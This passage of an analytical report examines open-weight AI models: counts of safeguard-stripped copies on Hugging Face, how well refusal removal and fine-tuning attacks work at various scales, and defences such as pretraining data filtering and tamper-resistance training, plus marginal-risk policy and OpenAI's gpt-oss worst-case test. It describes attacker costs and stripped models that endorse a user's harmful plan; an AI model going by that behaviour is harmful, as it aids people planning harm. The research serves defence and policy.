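| Hardware to run the model | A laptop for the smallest, a server or more for the largest | The same, unless somebody hosts the copy |

Hardware is the hardest cost to reduce for frontier models, even after compression. Altered copies tend to be small. 10a Labs found that 41% of them have between 3 billion and 8 billion weights, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards. Hosting can also spare users the cost of hardware. One company sells access to an altered model with 24 billion weights for 20 cents per million input tokens, which is far cheaper than buying a computer. An altered copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need far more expensive machines, and either a host willing to dedicate them to it or a user able to rent them.

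### How many altered models are there?

Casper (2025), in a November talk titled *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, estimated that Hugging Face hosted about 7,000 models fine-tuned to have no safeguards. He searched the site for the labels that people attach to such models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had already used a more elaborate search and found 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on the same site.

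The newer count by 10a Labs explains some of the difference. 10a Labs found 12,360 relevant entries on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, but only 3,471 were original altered models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies of those originals, which other people had repackaged to run on ordinary computers. The rest were training datasets and blends of several models. A count based on labels alone can be too high, because about 30% of the entries in the initial search were irrelevant, or too low, because nobody has to label an altered model or publish it. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort the entries and did not check its accuracy against human judgments.

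These counts are weak evidence of how many people are dangerous. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the average altered model has 15,461 downloads, but only about 8% of the models have more than 10,000. The ten most popular account for at least a seventh of all downloads. 10a Labs also looked at 1,643 programs that people had built on altered models. It classified a quarter as explicitly malicious, but the largest category was general-purpose chatbots. Many people may use altered models simply because they dislike refusals.

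The counts do show that modified models spread through sharing. Each original has 2.4 repackaged copies on average, usually published by someone other than the original's maker. Three accounts produced 52% of those copies, so Hugging Face could slow the supply by acting against a few accounts. But when one of the three disappeared from the site, copies of its work kept circulating elsewhere. For small and medium models, the first premise therefore holds for almost anyone who can install a program, because someone else has usually undone the alignment already.

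### Does it work on the largest models?

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 100 billion weights, and the leading open-weight models are many times larger. It is less certain that safeguards can be removed at that scale, and removing them can degrade the model. If a tampered model complied with every request but had become much worse at biology or programming, the safeguards would still have served their purpose.

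Alignment isn't always easy to remove, even from small models. Reblitz-Richardson applied one simple kind of edit to several of them. It eliminated refusals on a set of harmful requests in Olmo and Qwen, but in Llama it only cut them from 90% to 47.5%. No edit of this kind worked on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The best usable one reversed 4% of its refusals, and another stopped 88% of them only by making the model write nonsense. A tamperer can switch to a different method, so these failures make removal harder but not impossible.

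Dombrowski and colleagues also found a loss of quality. After they retrained Llama models to comply, an AI grader typically rated the models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the original models' answers. But the loss shrank as the models got larger, which counts against the objection. Their other method, which edits the weights without retraining, left quality about the same.

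*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on the effect of model size. It reports that removing alignment from a 320-billion-weight model cut refusals by 41 to 89 percentage points across seven tests, with no detected change in capability. This is strong evidence against the idea that size or a modern design protects a model. It isn't conclusive, because a cut of 41 points can leave many refusals in place, and Kimi K3 is almost nine times as large as the model tested. Removal will most likely work on the largest models too, though with more effort and with some refusals remaining after the first attempt.

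Standard ability tests may also miss some of the damage. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two mid-sized models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, with copies whose weights had been edited to remove refusals, a technique known as abliteration. Each model predicted from the same evidence whether a Polish share would rise or fall in the coming week, making 21,600 predictions in total. The original models never refused this task, so any change in the altered copies' answers was a side effect. The altered copies predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Both used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise their own decisions, though Gemma's stated confidence fell slightly while Qwen's rose. The altered copies still followed instructions almost as well as the originals.

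The altered models judged the same evidence differently, but the study doesn't show that they became less able, because none of the four versions could predict share prices. The change in judgment could matter to someone who relies on a model stripped of its refusals for work they can't check. For example, a model that has become more optimistic may not tell an amateur in a laboratory that a step has probably failed. Fafuła also had to discard a first set of results because the altered Gemma came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions. People who download a stranger's altered copy can also get faults like this.

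### Do a model's values go with its refusals?

Someone who only wants to remove a model's refusals might accidentally change its values too. If so, the many people who use these models for harmless purposes would be using ones that give less weight to honesty or to other people. If the values survive, the model might still warn a user about a danger or decline to deceive someone, even though it scores zero on a test of refusals.

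Reblitz-Richardson gave three models with 7 or 8 billion weights a set of 48 moral scenarios before and after an edit meant to remove their refusals. Olmo's score went from 36 correct judgments to 38 and Qwen's from 42 to 39, differences that random edits of the same size could also produce. Llama's fell from 36 to 29, while random edits left it at about 36. Llama was also the model whose refusals only halved, and a weaker version of the edit worsened its judgment without reducing its refusals at all. His explanation is that Llama's refusals draw on a wide range of moral content, so removing them damages that content too, while Olmo's depend mainly on recognising harm. With so few models, this is only a hypothesis. If it is right, developers could make refusals harder to remove cleanly by tying them more closely to the rest of a model's moral understanding.

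But a model can judge correctly that something is wrong and still help with it. After the same edit, Olmo complied with 100% of a set of borderline requests, up from 75%, although its moral judgment was as good as before. The test of moral scenarios measures whether a model can tell right from wrong, but a model's values also include whether that judgment affects what it does.

*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) includes interviews with models whose refusals had been removed, about hypothetical situations in which a user plans to do harm. The models tended to describe themselves as tools and to defer to the user's autonomy. One still used the language of concern for the victim, saying "I also support the victim's right to safety, dignity, and freedom from harm", but it supported the user's plan and offered to refine it. This evidence is anecdotal. The quotations are selected, and what a model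 says about itself in an interview may not match how it behaves.

None of these studies tested the values that matter most for loss of control, such as whether a model working alone admits a mistake or stays within its permissions. A good test would give a frontier model and its stripped copy the same long assignments, with no harmful requests, and compare what they did. Fafuła came closest to this design with the share predictions, and found unintended changes.

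## How far that cost can be raised

Researchers have tried two ways of making a published model harder to misuse. They can keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model has little to reveal once its refusals are gone, or train the finished model to resist later tampering. Developers have been slow to adopt either in a form that survives tampering. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed seven developers with published weights, including OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the models it listed.

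Most experiments measure resistance in training steps. In each step, a program runs a small batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights once. If a safeguard withstands 500 steps, the model still does badly at the harmful task after 500 adjustments.

### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in how much text about dangerous biology the team had removed from the training data.

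The team used two filters to find that text. The first was a list of terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on worrying subjects. Any training document with two or more of these terms went to the second filter, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so running it took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

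The team then tested the models on biology that is harmless in itself but would be useful for weapons. Multiple-choice tests of this kind are easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original set. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

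The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the missing biology over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored none of the missing biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. So filtering also protects against users weakening a safeguard by accident.

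Filtering fails when somebody supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the right abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also gave it the text. They point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. That is only partly reassuring. Human experts search the scientific literature better than novices, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks the knowledge but has a search tool does worse on complicated real tasks than a large model that has the knowledge.

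These models were also weak. The team stopped training once the unfiltered one got half of the original biology questions right, and didn't train any of them to hold a conversation. They also tried training models on deliberately false biology, rather than only withholding knowledge, but this gave no clear improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

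### Does filtering get stronger as models grow?

Dropping whole documents removes harmless text along with the dangerous parts. An article about genetically modified sweet potatoes, for example, may contain just two sentences on growing vaccines in them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. After document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth. Both effects grew with the size of the model.

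The figure of 7,000 measures how little medical knowledge the filtered model has before anyone attacks it, not how much retraining it takes to undo the filter. Rathi and Radford measured that separately. Restoring the knowledge took 13 times as much retraining after token filtering as after a standard method of "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much as after unlearning.

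In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needs before the model predicts medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. For a model with about a billion weights, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much text, whereas in their smallest model suppression only tripled the amount. Suppression damaged the model's knowledge of biology slightly more than filtering alone did, but far less than it damaged the model's knowledge of medicine.

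This is a large improvement, but on a very small number. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion that the billion-weight model saw in pretraining. It is also far less than the 305 million tokens of *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments used different endpoints. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the model could predict medical articles, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their model could answer questions. A model probably picks up the vocabulary and style of medical articles long before it learns the facts in them.

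In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that one of the long *Deep Ignorance* attacks takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs about $50. These figures assume the attacker has the skill to run the attack and already has suitable training text.

Their own experiments used protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as language models learn from text. The team left all viral proteins out of the training data, then later fine-tuned the models on those proteins. Fine-tuning even the largest model, with 3 billion weights, until it recovered cost between $47 and $79. This took about fifty times as much computing as the 150-million-weight model needed, so size makes recovery more expensive, but from a very low base. An attacker would also have little trouble finding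 the data, because the missing sequences are in a public database.

The filter also removed knowledge unevenly. In the largest model, it badly damaged predictions of how mutations affect retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but barely changed those for the family that includes influenza. A developer who filters out a subject still has to check which parts of it the model has lost.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also disputes what *Deep Ignorance* measured. It describes a way to rearrange some of a model's weights without changing its answers, using no new data or training. After this treatment, attacking one of the *Deep Ignorance* models took more steps than attacking another that had seen less of the dangerous text. The number of steps therefore depends partly on how the weights are arranged, not only on the knowledge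 the model contains, so a high count doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. An attacker who understood the rearrangement could presumably reverse it.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in few places. The outcome of a particular virus experiment may be in only a handful of papers, and a model trained on none of them can't work it out by general reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering does less against toxicity or a willingness to help with crimes. Neither takes special knowledge, and a model can learn either from a few examples.

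Hacking is mostly a skill, and largely the same one as programming. Someone breaking into a program reads its code and notices, for instance, that it doesn't check an input it should. A programmer fixing the fault has to notice the same thing. A developer could remove manuals on writing malicious software from the training data, but removing everything that teaches a model to find mistakes in code would ruin its ability to program, which many customers pay for. This would help explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro remained good at hacking after Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from its training.

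Lost hacking skill should also be easier to restore than lost biology knowledge. An attacker can have the model attempt break-ins on practice programs, use a computer to check which ones succeeded, and train the model on the successes. There is no comparable automatic check for attempts at growing a virus, so teaching a model the missing biology requires documents that experts have written or checked. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology, chemistry and hacking questions and documents behind tests like theirs cost more than $200,000 to produce. Dangerous text might be much harder to get. They think this may become the main obstacle for attackers, though nobody has worked out how good the text would have to be.

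Because the protected model knows less about viruses, it is less useful to biologists making vaccines. But a legitimate researcher can put the relevant papers in the prompt, which is also how an attacker would get around the protection.

### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer who can't remove a skill might still make it hard to bring out. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which most later work builds on or challenges. In TAR, the developer repeatedly acts as the attacker. For the mathematics tutor, the developer would fine-tune a temporary copy to flatter pupils, see how well that worked, and adjust the original so that the same attack would work less well next time.

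This makes it a problem with two levels, because the developer's best choice of weights depends on what an attacker would then do with them. Let *w* be the weights the developer will publish. On the inner level, a simulated attacker starts from *w* and takes a fixed number of steps that reduce *H*, the penalty for failing to predict harmful text:

*w*′ = the weights reached from *w* after *k* steps of reducing *H*.

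On the outer level, the developer looks for the *w* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ · E[*R*(*w*′)] + μ · *U*(*w*).

*R*(*w*′) measures how far the attack succeeded, using the attacked weights. For dangerous knowledge, *R* is low when the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over many possible tokens, which means it can't predict what comes next. E is the average over different simulated attacks, since the developer can't know which one a stranger will choose. *U*(*w*) measures lost usefulness in the published model. It combines the ordinary prediction penalty on harmless text with a penalty for changes in the model's internal activity on that text. λ and μ set how much weight the developer gives to *R* and *U*. Tamirisa and colleagues used λ = 4 and μ = 1 for biology.

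If μ were zero, the developer could make the sum very small by filling the model with noise, which would make it useless for both harmful and legitimate purposes. Setting λ to zero would make this ordinary training.

The choice of *R* mattered a great deal. The team tried the obvious choice, which is to make the attacker's own penalty *H* as high as possible after the attack. The model learned to make the penalty rise sharply for the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered after that. Rewarding uncertainty instead eventually held the attacker back throughout the simulated attack.

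In the main experiments, the developer made 750 adjustments to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, and each simulated attack lasted 64 steps. The team then tried up to 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows the share of questions the models answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | Original model | With TAR, before attacks | With TAR, after attacks (average) | Other subjects, without and with TAR |
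|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

A standard unlearning method looked just as good before the attacks, but its biology score climbed back to 64.9% afterwards, so TAR was an advance. However, TAR also lowered the model's scores on unrelated subjects by 7 to 13 percentage points, a loss few companies would accept in a product that has to compete for users. TAR did much less to protect refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Some kinds of attack that the developer hadn't simulated also worked better than the rest.

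### What other people's tests found

Within months, other researchers re-examined TAR and an earlier defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024). They found that small changes to an attack, such as a different random seed or step-size schedule, could overturn the original results, and they cautioned against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state.

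Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) replaced scattered tests like these with a common one, *TAMPERBENCH*. They ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 models with up to 8 billion weights, trying 40 settings for each attack on each model. Two of the nine were fine-tuning on harmless data, to imitate a careless user. The others included training on harmful answers, training in other languages, and training the model to obey a particular form of trick prompt. A grader scored each answer to a harmful request from 0, for no help, to 1, for specific and convincing help. The researchers counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability, since a tampered model that produces nonsense is of little use.

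Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after at least one attack. Five were versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model that other teams had published with defences built in. The most effective of these defences, TAR, lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. But the TAR model scored 0.18 for general ability, against about 0.45 without the defence, and only part of that gap came from answering in the wrong format. CRL reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning but did almost nothing against deliberate attacks. The other three defences gave no clear protection.

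Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models. TAR again did best, but it lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks on only one of the three, from 0.85 to 0.79. Four others (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the two conversational models within 0.04 of their undefended scores. The other two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, destroyed most of the Llama models' general ability and still left the harmfulness score at 0.70 or higher.

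Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. After some tuning, Booster cut the harmfulness score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records without noticing that a few are toxic. The same tuned defences failed under the full attack.

Size didn't help either in smaller trials, where a model with 32 billion weights and another with 70 billion were about as easy to tamper with as their 8-billion-weight relatives, or easier. But Hossain and colleagues tested only safeguards that make models refuse harmful requests, not data filtering, so their ranking doesn't count against filtering.

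### Why these defences wear off

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) argue that the failures have a common cause. They sorted fifteen defences by their intended effect on an attacker. Most are meant to keep the model from changing much, so that harmful training makes little progress. Three are meant to make the model lose its general abilities if an attacker succeeds in making it harmful.

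Underneath, they found four basic recipes:

- Make the safe behaviour stable against any small change to the weights or to the model's internal activity.
- Scramble the internal features that a harmful answer would use.
- Simulate an attack and prepare for the result, as TAR does.
- Tie harmful and harmless abilities together, so that improving one damages the other.

Each recipe protects the model only against the attacks its developer anticipated. The developer has to choose how large a "small change" can be and when a simulated attack stops. After release, an attacker can exceed those limits, and enough further training moves the weights outside the region the defence covers. The features that the developer scrambled can form again, and the attacker can train on harmless examples as well as harmful ones to repair any damage the trap causes.

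The developer can't fix this by simulating longer attacks. If each of TAR's 750 adjustments uses one new attack of 64 steps, the developer simulates 48,000 steps in all. Preparing in the same way for attacks of 10,000 steps would take 7.5 million, and an attacker could then train for 20,000 steps.

To test the argument, Zloczower and colleagues put six of the defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, with three passes through the set at each of three learning rates (the size of each adjustment). That made 72 runs of 3,375 steps. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on the 0-to-1 scale that Hossain and colleagues used. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. In most runs the harmfulness rose during the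 first pass, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so the defences didn't delay it much.

One defence, VAA, did hold on the model Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069. But VAA lowered Zephyr's general ability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack, and the score fell further under attack. On another model, VAA partially failed while the model's general ability collapsed. A model in that state is of little use to an attacker or anyone else.

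The six defences tested did not include TAR or any defence that relies on scrambling features. The experiment did each run only once, with one set of harmful examples. It still shows that the usual way of reporting these defences, with a single figure for an attack of fixed length, gives little information about what happens if the attacker continues.

### Hundreds of steps or ten thousand?

Casper and colleagues estimate that attackers can undo ordinary safety training and unlearning within dozens of fine-tuning steps. The best methods designed to resist tampering last several hundred steps when outsiders test them. *Deep Ignorance* reports resistance for 10,000 steps. Casper and O'Brien led both papers, so the difference doesn't reflect a disagreement between rival research groups.

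Some of the confusion comes from the units. Papers on defences often report the number of examples a model withstood, and at 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples is only 625 steps. Results also depend on who runs the test, because a team that designs a defence usually tries the attacks it had in mind, while an outsider looks for one that works. The estimate of several hundred steps comes from outsiders, and the 10,000 figure comes from the team that built the filtered models, although that team attacked them for longer than the earlier studies it reviewed.

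Most of the difference is probably real, though. A few hundred training steps can recover knowledge that refusal training or unlearning left in the weights, but if the training data was filtered, the attacker has to teach the model facts it has never seen.

The gap nearly disappears when measured in money. Casper and colleagues say that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, which agrees with the $50 that Maiwald and colleagues calculated. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that anyone who can run 100 steps already has the chips, code and skill to run thousands. Filtering mainly adds the cost of finding good text to train on.

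### Which attackers would a tenfold rise deter?

No one has published the cost of restoring filtered knowledge to a model as large as Kimi K3. If training costs rose in proportion to size, the $50 attack on a 6.9-billion-weight model would cost about $20,000 on a model with 2.8 trillion weights. This is a rough guess, because many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which makes training cheaper, and the amount of text needed may also change with size. It still helps in judging a defence that makes the attack ten times as expensive.

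A rise from $50 to $500 would end most casual experiments by hobbyists, and a cost of $20,000 is out of their reach even without a defence. But hobbyists can usually download somebody else's altered copy, so the defence deters them only until someone shares one.

A criminal group would treat the cost as a business expense. A small gang might not risk $200,000 on a model that could be no better at fraud than an older one, and would probably use the older one. A gang that already earns millions from ransomware could pay, and would if it expected the model to make a profit. But these groups mainly want help with hacking and deception, where filtering works worst, so they may never face the higher cost.

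For a state, the difference between $20,000 and $200,000 is trivial. A government with a weapons programme also has biologists who can write the missing text, and some governments could train their own model. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude such attackers by assuming that nobody will spend a large fraction of the model's pretraining cost.

A tenfold rise in cost could matter most to a small group that wants to cause an epidemic and has some money but little expertise. The group could perhaps find $20,000 for computing. It would have more trouble assembling reliable text on a subject its members don't understand, and it couldn't easily tell whether the retrained model's instructions were correct. But if another model of similar ability has had no filtering, the group can use that one instead, or have it write the training text.

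Raising the cost of undoing a safeguard helps less when people share modified models, though sharing is perhaps less of a problem for filtered knowledge than for refusals. Suppose 1,000 people would undo a safeguard and publish the result, and a tenfold rise in cost deters 99% of them. Ten would remain, and only one has to publish the model for everyone else to get it without the safeguard. This is roughly the situation with refusals, which many people remove because they find them annoying. Far fewer people mind that a model lacks virology knowledge, and someone who has spent $200,000 teaching it virology for an attack has no obvious reason to give the result away.

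## What a release adds to the danger that already exists

Someone planning an attack already has search engines, textbooks, closed models and every open-weight model that came out before today. A new model may be capable enough to help cause a catastrophe, as the pessimists' fourth premise requires, and still make no difference, because the attacker could have used an equally good one last month. The publisher's decision therefore turns on marginal risk, which is the danger that a release adds to what people could already do without it:

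marginal risk = danger if the company releases the model − danger if it does not.

Most of the difficulty comes from the second term, because nobody can observe the world in which the company kept the weights. An assessor has to pick a baseline to stand in for that world, such as the internet, the best closed model or the best existing open-weight model. A model that explains virology better than Wikipedia but worse than a closed chatbot adds some danger if the baseline is the internet, but perhaps none if it is the best closed model.

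### Six steps, applied to phishing

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating marginal risk, based on how computer security experts analyse threats. They then graded seven earlier studies against the steps, one for each of seven kinds of misuse. Hazell's study, one of the seven, covered spear phishing (scam emails that look personal). Hazell worried that scammers with little skill could use a language model to write them.

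| Step | What the assessor has to establish | What Hazell's study provided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | A clear account of low-skilled scammers who outsource the writing |
| 2. Existing risk | How much harm happens without open models | Examples of successful scams, but no estimate of the total harm |
| 3. Existing defences | What already stops the threat | Little on how well email services and operating systems block scams |
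| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add, given steps 2 and 3 | Nothing on whether the new emails get past those defences |
| 5. Ease of defence | How defenders could respond | Some AI-based defences, but not whether anyone needs them |
| 6. Assumptions | What would change the answer | No discussion of, for instance, whether writing was already cheap |

The fourth step matters most. Email filters can catch a scam whether a person or a model wrote it. Suppose writing makes up 10% of a scammer's costs, and the rest goes on finding targets, getting past filters and collecting the money. If a model did the writing perfectly and for free, the same budget would pay for only about 11% more scams. A model that could also find targets and keep up the conversation would add many more, so an estimate of the danger added by 2023 models may be far too low for 2026 agents.

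Kapoor and colleagues judged six of the seven studies incomplete. One was the paper by Seger and colleagues, whose section on hacking didn't compare open models with closed ones or with information already online. An incomplete study may still be right, they add, but it can't show by itself that open models increase the danger. In their own preliminary estimates, open models added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws. They added a great deal to the danger from fake sexual images of real people, since anyone could tune an open image model to a particular victim and run it on a phone. The estimate for software flaws assumed that better models wouldn't much change the balance between attackers and defenders. It predates models like Kimi K3.1 Pro that exploit real flaws, so it would need to be redone.

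Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't weigh risks against benefits or cover risks that nobody has thought of. They also left AI takeover out of the analysis. The burden of proof is a bigger difficulty. If missing evidence counts in favour of release, a developer may publish a model whenever nobody has yet shown an increase in harm. That is tolerable for phishing, where people can count the scams and adjust. With pandemics, the first good evidence might be an outbreak, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that we may notice a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused a model that crossed it.

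### How the American government used the idea

In July 2024, an agency of the US Commerce Department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them. NTIA (2024) based this on marginal risk, and counted a danger as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- The danger is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are not.
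- It is greater than the danger from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models whose weights are already public.

NTIA's position was provisional. According to FedScoop, it wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence, and said later action could include limits on access. NTIA also conceded that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another one, and that research on released models reveals little about future ones. The evidence that would justify restricting a model might come too late to prevent its release.

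The Trump administration has since built its policy around early access for government testers. In a June 2026 executive order, it asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported from anonymous sources that the resulting framework would not apply to open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the exemption covers models from American companies and that submission is voluntary even for closed models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that exempt models could still face review after a leap in capability, which would fit the reports that Amodei welcomed. In mid-October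 the White House had still not published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covers.

If the reports are right, the government tests closed models, which their developers can withdraw, but exempts open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. Judged by the danger a release adds, the exemption makes sense if open models trail closed ones and attackers can use the closed ones anyway, but the second condition needs evidence. Congress has shown more interest in producing open-weight models than in restricting them. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the committee on the Chinese Communist Party, recommended building an American alternative to China's open-weight models. Industry is also lobbying in favor of open-weight models. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access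 to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports an appeal from the Business Software Alliance that stresses lower costs.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous someone else could make the model. This is probably the most thorough test of its kind that a developer has described.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, and then tried to make it as good as they could at biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

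In biology, the researchers tested whether the model could answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, had the practical know-how that experts seldom write down, and could find mistakes in laboratory procedures. For one test, scientists wrote out procedures that they had used themselves and that weren't online, then introduced errors for the model to diagnose. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. To test hacking, the researchers had the model try to solve puzzles from security competitions and break through five simulated networks, which takes a long chain of steps.

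The comparison included three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and one closed model, OpenAI's o3. For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent an attacker who had tricked the public version.

| Altered gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on practical know-how, worse on OpenAI's other tests, similar on SecureBio's | Level or worse on every test |
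| Other open-weight models | Level or slightly better on most tests, clearly better at diagnosing errors | No comparison |
| Human experts | Better at written questions, worse at correcting procedures | No measurements, but no model broke through a simulated network without hints |

OpenAI used these results to judge both how dangerous the model was in absolute terms and how much danger its release would add. Its internal rules define a "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, and the altered gpt-oss was generally below o3. As for the added danger, on most of the biology tests some other open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss did without web access. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publication might add a little biological capability but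 would not significantly advance the frontier. They say this contributed to the decision to publish.

Wallace and colleagues altered gpt-oss but not the open-weight models they compared it with. They point out that this underestimates how dangerous the other models could become. The comparison therefore overstates how much danger gpt-oss added, which errs on the side of caution.

Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI made the decision without outside oversight and against a baseline that keeps changing. The first objection is only partly right, because METR (2025), an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. But OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR had no power to stop the release. The second objection is harder to answer. Petropoulos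 and colleagues also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similar models within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

The scores are now out of date. Open-weight models that struggled with simulated networks in 2025 have been replaced by models that exploit real software, as Moonshot's and Z.ai's own figures show. The design is still useful because it compares an altered model with named alternatives before release.

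### What later tools can draw out

A test before release measures what one team could bring out with the tools available that year. Wallace and colleagues list several ways a later attacker might do better than they did. They used small training sets, gave the model only basic tools, and didn't put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Several agents working together might also have got further than a single one.

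Wallace and colleagues found that having the model answer a biology question many times and taking the most common answer didn't raise its scores, but repeated attempts did help with hacking. They estimate that with 367 attempts at each hacking puzzle, the model would solve 75% of the professional-level ones at least once. An attacker who tries this on a live network would probably attract attention, but someone searching downloaded code for flaws can fail hundreds of times without anyone knowing. Cheaper computing makes repeated attempts more practical every year, even if the weights never change.

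*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), produced by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the publisher of GLM-5.3, recommends testing a model again after any material change in its training, tools or form of release. Once a model's weights are published, though, a worrying result can only be used to warn defenders and inform the next release.

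A small difference in test scores can also mean a large difference in danger. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each of which must work the first time, and a model gives an amateur an 80% chance at each. The whole attack succeeds 0.8^10 of the time, or about 11%. If a new model raises the chance at each step to 84%, it scores only 5% better on a test of single steps, but the whole attack succeeds about 17% of the time, nearly two thirds more often. Real steps aren't independent, and an attacker can often retry a failed one, which would shrink the difference. Still, most of the biology tests in the gpt-oss study measured single steps of this kind.

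### Ten releases that each add 5%

Even if every assessor measured marginal risk correctly, total risk could grow without any single release looking alarming. Suppose the danger from today's open-weight models is 100, and each new release adds 5% to the existing total. After *n* releases, the danger is 100 × 1.05^*n*.

| Release | Danger afterwards | Added to the previous total | Added since the start |
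|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 5th | 128 | 5% | 28% |
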